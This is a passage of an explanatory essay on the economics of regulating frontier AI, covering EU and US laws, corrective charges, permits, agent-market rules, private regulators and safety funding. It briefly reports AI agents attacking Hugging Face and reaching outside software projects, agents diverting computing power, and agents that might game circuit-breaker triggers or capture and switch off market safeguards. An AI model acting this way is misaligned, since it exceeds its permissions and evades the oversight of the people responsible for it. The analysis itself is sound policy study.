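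The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

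Two American states have passed laws that mostly require disclosure.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
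| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The main duties in both states fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

None of the three laws sets up a licensing scheme, in which a developer needs a regulator's approval before releasing a model. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not include that rule. In Europe, a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the Act. CSET points out that the Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as they decide in advance. Deciding in advance stops a company from relaxing its limits a week before a launch, but a company that would bear only a twentieth of the harm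 may set a high limit on risk to begin with.

Licensing could keep models in the "dangerous valley" off the market, where a model is safe enough to sell but still too risky for society. However, the regulator would have to estimate the chance of an accident, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The size of the fine matters more when compliance is expensive. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could save €300 million by skipping a required safeguard. The largest EU fine would be €1.5 billion, so the developer would be better off complying if its chance of paying that fine were above 20%. A $1 million fine would not deter it, but may be enough to make a company publish a document, which is most of what California requires.

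These laws address catastrophes much better than gradual harm. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Advertisements growing duller across a thousand companies would not meet that definition. The EU's definition is wider, and its Code requires developers to consider manipulation of large populations as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and small, cheap models can also fill a forum with junk. Pricing agents that keep prices high are a matter for competition law.

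The AI Act does address one kind of erosion through a separate transparency rule. Since August, new systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to put a machine-readable mark in their output, and older systems had until 2 December to comply, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). If the marks survive copying and editing, a forum could filter out machine-written posts automatically.

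### Charges and permits

A minimum standard gives a company no reason to do better than the minimum. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, charges the company for every unit of harm it causes. The company can then decide which of its activities are worth the tax.

Suppose each automated post takes up 30 cents' worth of the forum's readers' and moderators' time. The retailer's first post of the month brings it $1 of business, and the value of each further post falls steadily, reaching zero at the thousandth.

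| Rule | Posts | Value to the retailer | Harm to the forum | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $500 | $300 | $200 |
| Charge of 30 cents a post | 700 | $455 | $210 | $245 |
| Ban | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With the charge, the retailer gives up the 300 posts that were worth less to it than the harm they did to everyone else. It also pays $210, which the forum can spend on moderators. A ban would remove the useful posts too.

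The forum could get the same result by issuing 700 permits and letting companies trade them, so that the most valuable posts still get made. When the regulator is unsure how companies will respond, a charge sets the price of posting but leaves the number of posts uncertain. Permits fix the number and let the price vary, so they are safer where damage rises steeply beyond some point, for instance if the moderators would all resign once the junk reached a certain level.

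Both methods need a base, meaning something that the regulator can count and that rises and falls with the harm. The number of posts is a reasonable base. Similarity between texts is a worse one, because a thousand identical slogans harm readers but a thousand identical answers about the boiling point of water don't. A tax on catastrophic risk would ideally be based on the chance of a catastrophe, but regulators have no way to measure that.

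Computing power is easy to measure, so it is a tempting substitute for harm as the thing to cap or tax. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable permits for the computing that AI companies use. They aim to cut energy use and to let academics and small companies profit from being efficient, and computing is a sensible basis for permits with those aims. They also review a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres, and object that it would unfairly penalise those that run on clean energy.

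Computing is a poor proxy for most other harms. A chatbot uses about as much computing to help a stalker find an address as to help a customer find a shop. Safeguards use computing too, so a tax on it would make filters like Anthropic's more expensive to run. Even when the harm was agents diverting computing power, a charge on AI capacity helped one industry and hurt another in Pinter's model. Computing is more useful for deciding which models to inspect, which is how the EU and the two states use it, than for deciding how much a developer should pay.

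Bornstein and Bedi mention another option that suits rare accidents better. A developer would pay a deposit before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. Because the state would already hold the money, a developer that went bankrupt would still lose it. But the deposit's size limits how much it deters, and someone would have to decide which problems the model caused.

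### Rules for markets of agents

Charges are easier to apply where software already records every transaction. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose such charges for AI agents that buy services from one another. They argue that human-level general intelligence might first emerge from many narrower agents that divide up tasks, rather than from a single model. Making each agent safe would then not be enough, and the marketplace would need its own rules.

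| Rule | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data fee | Agents pay more to add data that a shared database already holds | Repetition is sometimes useful |
| Micro-tax | Every exchange between agents costs a tiny amount | It also falls on useful exchanges |
| Circuit breaker | Unusual activity slows or stops trading | Agents may learn to stay just below the trigger |
| Stake | An agent deposits money and forfeits it for harmful conduct | Somebody has to judge the conduct correctly |
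| Verified identity | Every agent is tied to a legally responsible owner | It covers only agents inside the market |

The data fee is a small-scale corrective tax on agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Software would compare each submission with the database's contents and charge a high fee for data that were 95% redundant. The micro-tax discourages agents from sending huge numbers of messages. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that bargains in 20 messages pays 2 cents, while one that sends a million pays $1,000.

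The stake must be larger when cheating is harder to detect. If an agent can gain $500 for its owner by cheating and the market catches one cheat in five, the stake has to exceed $2,500. Small firms may not be able to lock up that much money, so better detection would also make it easier for them to enter the market.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping some of the triggers hidden and changing them, as financial auditors do, so that agents cannot adjust their behaviour to avoid them. The harder problem is that the rules bind only agents inside the market. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's incident reached real software projects over the open internet, where no operator could have frozen their stake. The proposal therefore separates the market from the internet and controls every channel between them. But agents are valuable because they can act in the world, and any channel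 that lets them do so can also let harm out.

### Private regulators and how to pay them

If a government lacks the expertise to inspect AI models, it could license private companies to do it. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and requires each developer to hire one of several competing private regulators. Competition should encourage these regulators to invent better tests.

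It could also encourage them to do nothing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a private regulator that chooses between careful and lax inspection. Careful inspection costs the regulator 1 unit more and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while lax inspection catches none. Developers see the regulator's choice and behave safely only if the inspection is careful.

One way to pay regulators is to give them a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. Another, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, is to pay every regulator and take the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour. The table shows a regulator's profit under each scheme when the payment is 1.2 units.

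| Regulator's choice | Developers' response | Profit with a bounty | Profit with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Behave safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Lax | Behave unsafely | 0 | 0 |

A bounty for catching unsafe developers fails because careful inspection deters the behaviour that would earn it. The regulator is better off saving the cost of careful inspection, so developers stay unsafe. The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence, so it works whenever the payment exceeds the extra cost of inspecting carefully.

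However, the threat to take the money back works only if someone discovers what the regulator missed. The government therefore still needs its own inspectors, though perhaps fewer than if it checked every model itself. The vigilant incentive also did not make every regulator careful when Bova and colleagues simulated regulators and developers copying their more successful peers. Some grew complacent after developers had behaved well for a while, and unsafe behaviour returned.

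### Paying for safety knowledge

Rules can require developers to use safety methods that exist, but somebody has to invent them, and each developer would like another to pay.

Suppose n developers share the benefit equally. Let X be their total effort, B√X the total benefit and c the cost of a unit of effort. One developer receives B√X/n, so it stops adding effort when

B / (2n√X) = c, which gives X = (1/n²) × (B/2c)²

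The last factor is the best level for the group, so all the developers together supply only 1/n² of it.

| Developers | Total effort, as a share of the ideal | Net benefit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 4% | 36% |
| 10 | 1% | 19% |

The real shortfall is probably larger, because the formula gives the developers the whole benefit and much of it goes to the public.

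Public grants can fill the gap, but small ones may only replace private money. Suppose the ideal spending is $1 billion and five developers would spend $40 million between them. If a government pays $30 million for the same research, the developers in this model cut their own spending to $10 million, and the total doesn't change. A grant raises the total only if it exceeds $40 million or pays for work the developers would not have done. A subsidy avoids this problem. If the government pays 80% of the cost, each developer compares a fifth of the benefit with a fifth of the cost, and together they spend the full $1 billion. But the subsidy would also give them a strong reason to relabel ordinary product research as safety work.

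Current programmes mostly give grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which pays outside teams to study how to keep AI systems under control, started with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including money from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own safety institute. Together the three programmes come to roughly $150 million over several years. In most of Jones's simulations, the best level of spending on reducing extinction risk was at least 1% of US GDP, which is about $290 billion a year. The $150 million leaves out other spending by companies and public bodies, and nobody knows how much risk a larger sum would remove. But the gap is wide enough that governments could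 spend far more before they had to worry about spending too much.

Choosing what to fund is also difficult, because some safety research makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues divide safety work into two groups. The first is work that a government can publish with little concern, such as testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans. The second is closely tied to capability, such as technical alignment research and methods for making systems more reliable, and they suggest sharing its results through trusted intermediaries. Public money suits the first group, since a company gains little advantage from that work. The second group may matter more for safety, though, and if it is left to developers, each will study the parts that help its own products.

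### Safety as a global public good

A country that pays for safety research or holds back a dangerous model protects foreigners too, so governments are tempted to free-ride, just as companies are. How much this matters depends on how individual efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that Samuelson's theory covers only goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. He imagined an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the island's protection equals the smallest contribution. For other goods, supply equals the largest contribution, because one success is enough for everyone.

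Scott Barrett later added two more types. The first three columns below come from his scheme, as reproduced in *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016). The AI examples show where each type might apply.

| Type | Supply depends on | Barrett's example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed effort | Everyone's total effort | Slowing climate change | Keeping the public web free of junk |
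| Weakest link | The least effort anyone makes | Eradicating a disease | Stopping models from helping to build weapons |
| Best shot | The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable way to control AI |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing to build dangerous systems |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | A common format for incident reports |

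Wulfsohn classes the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system as a best-shot good, which one rich country might solve in its own interest. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on a few key technical problems. But adopting a method is closer to a weakest-link good, because the method protects people only if developers use it. If the best laboratory finds a way to control its models and a rival skips it to save time, the world is still exposed to the rival's model.

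The weakest link is also only an approximation, because risks add up. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 13.5%. Halving the risk from all four careful developers would reduce it to 11.8%, while halving the risk from the careless one would reduce it to 8.7%. Help and pressure should therefore go first to the least careful developer, wherever it is. Rich countries can often strengthen the weakest link against disease by paying for vaccines, but a careless AI developer may be one of the world's richest companies, and money alone will not persuade it to slow down.

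That makes restraint important, but agreements on restraint are hard to enforce. Barrett finds the same problem with summed-effort goods and with most weakest-link goods. Wulfsohn, who assumes that governments will lead the development of superintelligence, fears that each will try to keep the benefits for its own country or its leaders' allies. Rivals who expected this would race and neglect safety. He takes some hope from the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no country has used since 1945 even when it might have gained a military advantage. The taboo rests partly on a shared understanding of how destructive a nuclear war would be. People agree less about the dangers of AI, and a training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test.

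The United States and China took first steps in autumn 2026. In September the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel is a coordination good, the easiest type to supply, because neither country gains by undermining it. After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Guardrails would be a form of mutual restraint, and without a text or any means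 of checking, neither country can tell whether the other is complying.

The EU is also pressing for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, Uuk reports. Poorer countries may resist a pact that the leading AI powers write for them. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their growth. The climate convention addressed that fear by giving countries common duties but different burdens. The case for unequal burdens is, if anything, stronger for AI, because a handful of countries build the most dangerous models and could restrain them while requiring little of other countries.

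### How governments can fail

A market failure justifies intervention only if the government can improve on the market, and regulators know much less about AI models than the companies that build them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高). The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to an open letter summarised by Uuk, the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check them.

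This is a good reason to start with duties that produce information. A regulator that receives every incident report can learn which safeguards fail before it decides which to require. The case for waiting is weaker, because companies have little reason to volunteer the information, so the regulator will know no more next year unless somebody makes them report it.

Established companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 5% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A large developer might therefore welcome strict rules that keep competitors out. California and New York reduce this danger by exempting smaller developers from the main duties, but a small company with a very capable model could then escape them, and it has the least to lose from a disaster. A threshold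 based on computing power avoids that gap but burdens some small firms. Central control of an agent market carries a similar risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured it, whether people or the agents themselves, could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

Rules can also delay things that people want. In Bova and colleagues' model, regulators who are better at catching unsafe developers also more often slow down development whose risks are low enough to be worth taking. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it might prevent. Suppose a model would bring society $4 billion of benefits a year, so a new test that delays it by three months costs $1 billion. If the test could help prevent a $50 trillion catastrophe, reducing the chance of that catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points would be enough to cover the cost.

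That arithmetic supports caution about catastrophes, but it can also justify almost any test, since nobody can measure a change of 0.002 points. Regulators should at least ask for evidence that a test detects the danger it is meant to detect, and drop tests that don't. The case for rules against slow erosion is much weaker, because the harm is smaller and the evidence for it is mixed. For example, a law requiring every retailer to prove its slogans were original would probably cost more than dull advertising does.
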